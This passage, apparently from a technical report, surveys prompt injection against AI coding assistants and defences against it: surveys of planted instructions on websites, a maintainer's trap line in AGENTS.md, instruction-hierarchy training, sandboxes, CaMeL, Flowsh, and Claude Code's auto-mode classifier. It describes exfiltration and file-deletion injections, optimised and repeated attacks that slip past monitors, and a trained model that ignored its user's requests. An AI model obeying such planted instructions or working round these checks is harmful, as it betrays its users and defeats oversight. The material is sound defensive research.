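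Counts of sites can also mislead. An instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely appeared on 1,018 sites, and a header field called X-LLM appeared on 1,017. These are almost certainly the same sites, perhaps run by customers of one hosting product, and they make up half the sites in the survey.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the confirmed instructions in Common Crawl, while 1.8% came from visitors' comments. Outsiders therefore rarely planted text on other people's pages in this sample, although that is the usual worry with bug reports. However, Common Crawl leaves out pages that need a login, and it could miss injections that a hostile site shows only to AI visitors.

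Google sorted the prompt injections it found by intent. Those it considered harmless included a hidden request for AI readers to change their tone and notes asking them to add useful context to summaries. It also found attempts to promote businesses and keep AI agents away, as well as a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found both harmless and malicious injections.

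The number in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive's contents also vary from month to month. Khodayari and colleagues found that 65.8% of their affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an injection then. This shows that many injections last a long time, but it can't be used to measure growth because the researchers did not look for pages that had an injection a year earlier and later lost it.

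An injection can be on a page without working. In the summarising test, models followed 3.9% of the injections when given the page as plain text and 1.1% when given the HTML. Removing the HTML removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model treats it as ordinary content. Many coding assistants convert pages to plain text to save tokens, which may make them slightly more likely to follow injections.

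Neither survey was designed to measure code repositories or skill registries, so their rates shouldn't be applied there. The same method would work poorly on a skill registry, where every file functions as an instruction to an AI. Reviewers would have to decide whether each instruction serves the person who installed the skill, which often means figuring out what its script does.

### Scanning for code that lets injections in

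GitHub has added checks for a related problem, application code that is vulnerable to injection. CodeQL, its engine for analysing code without running it, gained a check for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript in July 2026, according to the changelog for version 2.26.0. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a separate feature, AI applications scanning, which checks pull requests for risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents.

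These tools look for a weakness in a program, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Suppose a help desk application copies each customer's message into the instructions it gives a language model. A scanner could flag the line that does the copying even if no customer has tried to inject instructions. It wouldn't flag the marigold comment, because the login code doesn't send anything to a model. A team that uses a coding assistant on a project with no AI features therefore gets little protection from this kind of scan.

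The approach suits flaws like RoguePilot, where software passed a stranger's issue to Copilot as if it were the user's request. The defect was in a few lines of ordinary code, which the software's developers could fix without predicting what an attacker would write.

An AI-based scanner is also a model that reads untrusted code. GitHub's AI Scan for pull requests, which looks for conventional vulnerabilities, doesn't use a repository's custom instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md. This keeps a project from influencing its own review through those files, but the scanner still has to read the code and its comments.

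### A planted instruction as a detector

Some project owners plant instructions themselves to find out which contributors are using an assistant carelessly. Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the Ghostty terminal program, put some in his projects' AGENTS.md files and code comments, according to *YouTube Summaries* (2026), a page that summarises a June video about the practice. The instructions get an assistant to add a line to its pull request in which the contributor mocks their own lack of skill. Anyone who read the pull request before submitting it would presumably delete the line. If it is still there, the maintainers can ban the contributor.

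The marker should have a very low false positive rate, since few people would write such a line about themselves. Its false negative rate is unknown and could be high, because an assistant may ignore the instruction or never load the file. The marker also misses contributors who have an assistant write everything, then read the result and remove the line. That fits Hashimoto's purpose, which is to catch people who submit work they haven't read.

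A marker becomes less reliable as evidence once it is well known, because people may repeat the line as a joke. The video discusses a pull request containing the line in Docusaurus, a Facebook project, and the summary traces the line to Ghostty's rule file. A marker can evidently turn up outside the project it was meant for, where it is weaker evidence of how the contributor worked.

It is debatable whether this counts as prompt injection. A project's owner may set rules for contributions, and OpenAI's policy is that assistants should generally follow AGENTS.md. But the assistant is working for the contributor, and the line would publicly insult them without their consent. The assistant should probably leave the line out and tell the contributor about the instruction, which would also defeat the marker. A rule that only requires contributors to disclose AI use is easier for an assistant to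 follow in good faith, although it doesn't show the maintainers whether anyone read the code.

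## Teaching the model to rank instructions by source

A detector is meant to catch injected text before the model acts on it, without changing the model. Developers can also try to make the model better at prioritizing instructions by source, either by adding text to its context or by training it. To tell whether either method works, they need to measure how differently the model treats the same sentence when it arrives as an instruction rather than as data.

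### The separation score

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed such a measure. They combine a task, some data and a short extra request called a probe. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text, the data is a sentence about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model runs once with the probe beside the task and once with it beside the data. It should answer the question about crows only in the first run. The separation score is the average difference between the two sets of responses:

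sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, which takes an instruction and some data and gives a probability to every possible response. The task is s, the data is d and the probe is x. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the probe would not change its output.

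Comparing the probabilities of all possible responses is impractical, so the practical version of the score checks for a witness, a word that is likely to appear only if the model answers the probe. The witness for the crow question is "murder", which rarely appears in a sentiment analysis. Suppose a model produces the witness in 80 of 100 cases when the probe is an instruction, and in 60 of those 80 when the probe is data. It ignored the probe as data in 20 of the 80 cases, so its separation score is 25%. Its utility score is 80%, the share of probes it answered when they were instructions.

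Zverev and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 9,160 such cases. GPT-4 had a separation score of 20.8% with an ordinary prompt. Gemma 2B had the highest score, 73.2%, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes it was meant to answer, so part of its score may have come from an inability to answer the probes. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they could do both tasks at once.

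Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%.

Later work has used the same test, including *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation into the model's architecture. The test counts every instruction followed from the data as a failure, so an assistant with a perfect score might ignore the README line about running the setup script even when the programmer wants it followed. The score measures whether a model can tell the two channels apart, but not whether it can judge which instructions in a file the user would want it to follow.

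### Defences written into the context

The easiest defences add text to the prompt. A developer can put delimiters around untrusted text, warn the model not to obey commands inside it, or repeat the user's task after it. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tests several of these defences on two open models. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of three fixed attacks.

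| Text added to the context | Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | Llama 7B (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Delimiters around the data | 50% | 73% |
| Warning about commands in the data | 35% | 79% |
| User's task repeated after the data | 55% | 38% |
| One example of ignoring an injection | 0.5% | 45% |

Delimiters did almost nothing, probably because they are just more text for the model to interpret. Each of the other additions helped one model much more than the other. The worked example appeared very effective on Llama 3, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

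More capable models benefit more from a prompt that tells them which instructions to follow. A prompt that marked the task and the data, and told the model to follow only the task, raised GPT-4's separation score from 20.8% to 95.3%. The same approach did not improve Gemma 7B's score. GPT-4 still obeyed hundreds of probes, and it may have had an advantage because it helped write the test. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark with four sources of instructions, where stating their order of priority in the prompt made little difference.

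These additions may also become less useful as models improve. In *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the higher-priority instruction made GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the model to rank its sources, additions of this kind reduced capability more and helped less, and some made the model less robust.

### Security skills for coding assistants

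A security skill is a much longer warning that lists signs of an attack and tells a coding assistant when to refuse. In *SkillShield* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write skills of up to 10,000 characters from known attacks. They put the whole skill in the system prompt from the start, because a malicious first request might otherwise persuade the assistant not to load it.

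The study tested six models in Mini-SWE-Agent on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding requests, using half of the benchmark to develop the skills and the other half to test them. Without a skill, 67.4% of attempts to make the assistant do something harmful on the computer succeeded. One skill covering every class of threat cut this to 43.6%, about the same as a separate classifier that screened requests (42.7%). A skill for a single class of threat cut it to 14.5%, but a developer would have to know in advance what kind of attack to expect. With the general skill, the average severity of the malware the models wrote fell from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

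The general skill is weak partly because of how the researchers wrote it. For skills covering a group of related threats, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time when a model had merged the single-class skills into one document. When the researchers instead pasted those skills together and cut the result to the same length, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time. Merging had evidently removed useful detail.

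None of this shows that a skill stops prompt injection. RedCode doesn't separate requests by source, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in project files. A rule against reading password files could help no matter who made the request, but a list of dangerous commands would do nothing about the marigold comment.

Some of the protection may also come from models failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them. With a general skill based on recorded failures, attacks on GPT-oss-120B succeeded only 7.4% of the time. Yet the model refused just 0.1% of the requests, down from 9.2% with no skill, and nearly all its attempts failed partway. Wu and colleagues count this as a reduction in harm, which it is, but the skill might also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They did not measure how many legitimate tasks the assistants completed, though when they gave the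 models descriptions of 731 ordinary coding tasks, the general skill made them refuse only 0.14% on safety grounds.

### Training on an instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. They made two kinds of training example, one to teach the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, and the other to teach it to disregard those that didn't.

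To create examples of compatible instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" and split them into pieces, which they placed at different levels of the hierarchy. The target response was the one the model would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. To produce examples for web browsing, they rewarded a second model for confusing the first with instructions planted in search results. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite those instructions.

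Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections in the results of tools other than the browser. General capabilities stayed about the same. The trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests, one with questions about its system message and one with prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues built both tests to be difficult and did not expect users to notice much difference. They also found the training worked far better than a system message explaining the hierarchy.

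The main problem for a coding assistant is that Wallace and colleagues trained the model to treat every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict and ignore it. That would include the README's setup line. They acknowledged that the rule needed refinement.

### Separate channels and preference training

StruQ, another method from 2024, puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data under different markers. The software also removes any of those markers that appear within the data, so an outsider can't forge the start of a new instruction. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) calls this removal step a secure front-end.

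Markers alone don't make the model respect the difference, so StruQ also fine-tunes it on examples whose data contains a second instruction. If x is such an input and y_w is the right answer to the real instruction, the training minimises

L = −log p(y_w | x).

This rewards the model for making the right answer more likely. It doesn't mention the wrong one. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters because a language model can produce an enormous number of different responses, so making one of them more likely takes little probability from any particular other. SecAlign, their successor to StruQ, therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the right one. The loss is a standard one called direct preference optimisation:

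L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here y_l is the answer to the injected instruction, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training began. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to those changes, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

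In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is to write a Python function. The data contains "Determine whether a number is prime", followed by a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer, y_w, is the function, and the rejected answer, y_l, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write these pairs by hand, because the injected question and its answer come from another example in the same dataset.

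At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the function is twice as likely as before and the dinosaur answer a thousandth as likely. The expression inside σ is then

0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.001) = 0.1 × (0.69 + 6.91) = 0.76,

and the loss falls to −log σ(0.76), about 0.38. Most of that improvement comes from the dinosaur answer. StruQ's loss would have registered only that the function had become twice as likely.

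On Llama 3 8B, optimised attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the original model, 45% after StruQ and 8% after SecAlign. In a judge model's ratings of ordinary answers, SecAlign did not reduce quality and StruQ reduced it slightly. On another set of tests, where an undefended model would score 50% for utility, SecAlign scored 46.6% and StruQ 18.9%.

### A model that ignored its user

Those tests used single questions and answers. Researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley later applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on AgentDojo's multi-step office tasks. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. *Meta-SecAlign* attributes much of this drop to SecAlign always putting its practice injections at the end of the data, which taught the model to ignore the last instruction it saw. In AgentDojo the last instruction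 is often the user's request, so the model sometimes returned an empty response.

The researchers moved about half of the practice injections to the beginning of the data. They also replaced the training answers, which came from an old OpenAI model, with answers the model itself had written before the training. Either change alone left the completion rate at 15.5%. With both, it rose to 84.5%, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.7% against the original model. Better security training is unlikely to improve office work by 25 points in general. The original model often failed to call a tool or got stuck in loops, which the training happened to fix. The other models tested lost one to two points.

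The retrained model also became better at treating commands as text to work on. When asked to reword imperative sentences, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. This would help a programmer who wants an assistant to edit a README without carrying out the instructions in it.

*Meta-SecAlign* also tested commercial models by placing injected instructions in tool results. GPT-5, released in August 2025, obeyed 0.2% of the injections in AgentDojo but 52.6% of the harmless probes that Zverev and colleagues wrote, such as a question about crows. Gemini 3 Pro obeyed 2.3% and 74.6%, respectively. Developers may not have tried to stop models from answering harmless questions, but these results fit the suggestion by Ye and colleagues that such models mainly recognise familiar attacks.

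The method assumes that the software already separates trusted text from untrusted text. *Meta-SecAlign* says the method offers no protection when the agent must decide which part of its input to follow, and a coding assistant must do this when it reads a README.

### OpenAI's training in 2026

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced the IH-Challenge training set in March. In the accompanying study, Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy role i's instructions, then

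Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model therefore follows each instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. This rule would let an assistant run the setup script. Taken literally, it would also make the assistant obey the marigold comment, because a summary can both describe the bug fix and contain the word "marigold". The definition needs an earlier step, like the one in the Model Spec, that decides whether a piece of text has any authority.

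The training tasks are deliberately simple. In one, a system message tells the model to include a certain word, and a lower-ranked message tries to stop it. A short program checks the answer, so there is no judge model to fool. A second model writes the lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it several times before the training step, so the attacks stay effective as the model improves. Some tasks contain a request that only looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose slightly, but the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

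GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday chat requests fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI describes these losses as minimal, which seems a little generous, though they are far smaller than SecAlign's on AgentDojo.

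Other researchers are adding more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from the platform's rules down to tool outputs, which gives the model ten pairs of levels to learn. It still puts all data and tool outputs on a single level, so a team's README would rank the same as a stranger's web page.

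The table compares each model before and after training. The models' ages matter, because only one of them came out in 2026.

| Training | Model and release date | Attacks | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | Optimised against the model | 97% to 45% | Answer quality down about 4.5 points |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | Optimised against the model | 97% to 8% | Answer quality unchanged |
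| SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | Fixed, in AgentDojo | 14.7% to 0% | Tasks completed: 59.8% to 6.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | Fixed, in AgentDojo | 14.7% to 1.9% | Tasks completed: 59.8% to 84.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6 27B, April 2026 | Fixed, in AgentDojo | 26.7% to 2.2% | Tasks completed: 89.7% to 87.6% |
| IH-Challenge | GPT-5 Mini, August 2025 | People with many attempts per task | 36.2% to 11.7% | Chat comparisons won: 71% to 66% |

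None of these tests used a coding assistant. The last row counts tasks in which a person eventually succeeded, so its attack rates aren't comparable with the others.

### Very unlikely is not impossible

Training adjusts how likely a model is to give each response to a given input. The preference loss approaches zero as the bad response becomes less likely, but it never reaches zero, and it covers only the inputs in the training set.

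A model can assign a tiny probability to a bad answer and still be vulnerable to attack. In one experiment on Llama 7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the bad answer to −140, or about one in 10⁶¹, and SecAlign reduced it to −300. Yet optimised attacks still succeeded against two other StruQ-trained models 27% and 45% of the time. The measured probability applies only to one exact answer to one kind of input, but an attacker can change the input and use any response that achieves their goal.

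The improved method was also vulnerable. Attacks on the retrained Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 47.1% of the time when the attacker could use the model's internals to search for text that worked. Anyone can run such a search on an open model, though few outsiders could on a closed one. *Meta-SecAlign* states that prompt injection is not solved.

One reply is that hardly anything in computer security comes with a guarantee, and that a low enough rate of obeyed injections may be acceptable. For the company whose assistants read a million tool results, 100 of them with injections, a model that obeys 1% of injections will obey about one. If another check stops nine in ten of the resulting actions, the company can expect one harmful action in ten million tool results. Many companies accept worse odds from their own staff clicking on malicious links. Chen and colleagues lean this way too, as they don't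 regard SecAlign as sufficient alone and expect developers to combine it with other defences.

The sum is valid only if the two layers fail for different reasons. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after the training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked each answer. The monitor stopped only about two-fifths of the attacks that still succeeded after training. The monitor was the same model with a different prompt, so it may have shared some of the weaknesses the attackers had found.

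Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed, even when the success rate per attempt is low. With the monitor, about 0.2% of single attempts succeeded. If a coding assistant had the same rate and attempts were independent, an attacker who opened 350 issues would have about an even chance of getting at least one through.

The case for layers is therefore strongest when the second layer doesn't read the attacker's text. For example, a sandbox that blocks a network connection will block it no matter how the attacker words the injected instructions.

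## Restricting and approving what the assistant does

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they hold even if the model has been misled. They also block some legitimate work, such as downloading a missing library, and someone then has to decide whether to allow it. People are bad at making that decision dozens of times a day, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer the option of letting a model decide instead.

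### Sandboxes, allow-lists and narrow credentials

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. Under the settings described in OpenAI's documentation page *Agent approvals & security*, Codex could fix the login bug and run the tests without asking, but it would need approval to edit a file outside the project folder or run a command that uses the network. A few places inside the project folder stay read-only, including the folder for Codex's own settings. Copilot lacked that protection in 2025, when a flaw let it edit the file that controlled its approval prompts.

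During setup, the cloud version of Codex can use the network and any secrets the user has supplied. Before the model starts work, the software removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the network. The model therefore can't follow an instruction in a source file to send those secrets to a stranger, because it no longer has them.

When a job needs credentials throughout, the best a team can do is limit what they give access to. An assistant that reviews pull requests needs access to the repository, but a token that can read only that repository can't expose another one. GitLost depended on an agent that could read private repositories across an organisation. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, Willison resolved to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

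Cutting off the network completely is often impractical. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that Codex's cloud version launched without network access, but users wanted a choice, partly because an assistant may need a library that nobody installed during setup. The usual compromise is a network allow-list, in which the user names the sites that commands may contact and the software blocks the rest. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

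Neither kind of limit restricts the changes the assistant makes within the project. If the marigold comment had asked for a change to the login code, Codex could have made it without leaving the project folder, and a human reviewer would have had to notice it. An allow-list also restricts only where a request goes, but whether the request is safe may depend on the data it carries.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) measured how much work different sandboxes prevent. GPT-6.2 Sol attempted 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, three times each. In a sandbox that allowed everything, the model completed 77.5% of runs. In one based on Claude Code's sandbox settings, which protected important configuration files and limited the network to common sites, it completed 64.4%. The strictest sandbox made files read-only and allowed connections only to package repositories. The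 model completed 1.9% of runs there, as expected, since few programming tasks can be done without changing a file. The middle result suggests that fairly ordinary restrictions prevented about a sixth of the work the model could otherwise do.

The researchers tested security on a separate set of office tasks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes as soon as it has read the planted text, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injection. Attacks succeeded in all 51 runs in the lax sandbox, 3 of 39 in the middle one and none of 39 in the strict one.

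### One coding task through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes how the system fixes a weakness in a two-model design he proposed in 2023. In both designs, the planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but untrusted text goes only to the reading model, which has no tools.

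Suppose a team keeps its code private but has a public page for bug reports. A programmer asks the assistant to install the version of the session library that issue 212 recommends, run the tests, and post the results on the issue. A stranger wrote the issue. Without seeing it, the planning model turns the request into a short program:

```
issue = read_issue(212)
version = ask_reader("Which version does this recommend?", issue, VersionNumber)
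install("session-library", version)
results = run_tests()
post_comment(212, results)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the value's sources and readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

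The first line fetches the issue and tags it as coming from a stranger and readable by anyone. The second line gives the text to the reading model, which must return only a version number. The issue might contain an instruction to run a command. That instruction could interfere with the reading model, but this model can't run anything, and the planning model never receives its answer. The interpreter stores the answer under the name "version".

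The stranger can still influence which version number comes back. The earlier design had this weakness, which CaMeL addresses with source tags. The version number carries the issue's tag because it came from the issue. The team might have a policy that allows an installation only if the package's name and version both come from the user or the project's own files. The name meets this condition because the planning model took it from the programmer's request, but the version does not, so the interpreter stops and asks the programmer.

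The test output comes from private code, so only the team may read it. The program's last line would publish it on a public page, so the interpreter again pauses for approval. This time there's no attack, and the programmer asked for the results to go there. The approval request is useful if the output contains something confidential and a nuisance otherwise.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any system that requires users to think about security policies.

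CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so the programmer might wait for a long test run before learning that the last step isn't allowed. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any of it runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as never publishing a release before the tests have run. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model how, so the model can try again. But the check has to allow for any number of passes through a loop, and it may reject some safe programs.

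### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL roughly halved the share of AgentDojo's office tasks that one model completed. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent using the same model. The attack success rate fell from 41.5% to zero. To save money, the researchers gave the planning model three attempts at a working program instead of ten, which they say lowered the completion rate from about 35%. In a separate run for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

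CaMeL's task completion rate depends a lot on the planning model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) cites earlier results in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks across AgentDojo's four applications, with one successful attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range was 1.4% to 53.8%. The paper doesn't list results without CaMeL alongside these, so they don't show how much CaMeL reduced task completion.

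Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 on the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace chat application. Together, the four models completed 20 of 84 runs with the policies on and 61 with only the separation between planning and reading. Some of the blocked tasks might have needed only a quick confirmation from a real user. But switching the policies off would also remove the check on the version number in the example.

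### Coding tasks that fit badly

The request about issue 212 contained nearly the whole plan, which is unusual. A programmer who asks for a fix to the login bug may not know which file is at fault, and a planning model can't identify it without reading the code. The work consists of reading an error, guessing at the cause, trying something and reading the next error. Hu and colleagues say this is why designs that plan first are poorly suited to software engineering.

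*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that such designs also struggle when the untrusted text specifies the steps. One example is a README instruction to run the setup script first. Setting up an unfamiliar project mostly means following such instructions, so a planning model that isn't allowed to read them has very little information to plan with.

Hu and colleagues tested complete separation on 232 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The model that could change the code could not see the issue or receive any message from the model that had read it. It fixed none of the bugs, while an undefended agent fixed 61.2%. Its failure was predictable, since nobody had told it what was wrong.

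Their own design, Twin Agent, lets the reading model pass on hints of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks first. It fixed 62.5% of the bugs at about twice the cost. None of the non-adaptive attacks succeeded, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 4.7% of runs, so allowing hints restores the ability to fix bugs but no longer guarantees that attacks fail. Twin Agent also treats the repository's contents as safe to read, so it would protect against an instruction in a bug report but not against the marigold comment.

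In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to isolate untrusted text. They match only one of these, the two-model design, to a general software engineering agent. They think it unlikely that any general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it relies on current kinds of language model.

They are more hopeful about narrow jobs. In one of their designs, a separate model reads each untrusted document and can return only a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. This design would work well for sorting bug reports, with each model choosing a label from a short list. At Cline, by contrast, the model that sorted bug reports could run shell commands.

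### Tracking what a command does

CaMeL's interpreter can follow values through the program it runs, but the line that runs the tests may start many other programs, each of which can read files and contact servers. Nobody can reliably predict from the text of the command what those programs will do.

Flowsh tracks these effects while the command runs. It keeps one label for the command and every program it starts. The label changes to "untrusted" when any of them reads untrusted data, and to "private" when any reads private data. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them at the end if the policy allows it. It has to check network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received.

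Flowsh would therefore let tests use the network freely if they had read only trusted files. If they had read both a stranger's file and the team's private code, Flowsh would hold back their requests to outside servers until the user approved them. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a later session can't treat a stranger's text as the team's own.

With Flowsh, GPT-6.2 Sol completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs and needed 0.4 approvals per completed task. In the lax sandbox, it would have needed 9.7 approvals per task if the user had to confirm every action the sandbox couldn't guarantee was safe. When nobody was available to approve actions, the model still completed 61.8% of runs with Flowsh. None of the 40 attacks on the office tasks succeeded.

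Terminal-Bench is an easy test for Flowsh, though, because Kim and colleagues labelled its files as trusted and public. An assistant that reads a stranger's bug report while working on private code faces a much harder case. On office tasks that combined untrusted and private data, the model completed 21 of 27 runs when someone could approve its actions, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task, but only 6 of 27 when nobody could.

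These tests used an ideal approver that denied every action an attack had influenced and approved all the others, but real users do much worse.

### How people answer permission prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They are more selective about the plans that Claude presents for approval, and reject 39% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

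To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not why. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

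Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers had refused just six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. People might pay more attention if the classifier handled the routine prompts and left them only a few a day, but the study didn't test that.

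This was Anthropic's own study, and the company published it to support making auto mode the default. The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own code, so wrong answers had no consequences for them, and a programmer whose production database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more alert than usual.

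The classifier's 89% block rate also calls for some caution, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how many of the harmless commands in those sessions the classifier would have blocked. Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions involved people's actual projects, an advantage over the experiment. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

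### Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic describes two layers. The first is a probe that scans tool results, such as files and web pages, before the assistant reads them. If a passage looks like an attempt to redirect the assistant, the probe adds a warning to the context but doesn't block the passage, so a false alarm does little harm.

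The second layer checks the assistant's proposed actions. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the design).

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the assistant's explanations or the results of its tools. Suppose the user asks for a bug fix, and the assistant opens a file that contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website. If the assistant tries to do so, the classifier can block the action without reading the file, because comparing the action with the user's request is enough. Leaving out the assistant's explanations also prevents the assistant from persuading the classifier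 to approve an action.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If the assistant tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier can't determine whether the assistant looked up the job's name or made it up.

The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier quickly decides whether to block an action, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning before it makes a final decision. Anthropic measured the check's errors on three sets of actions.

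| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

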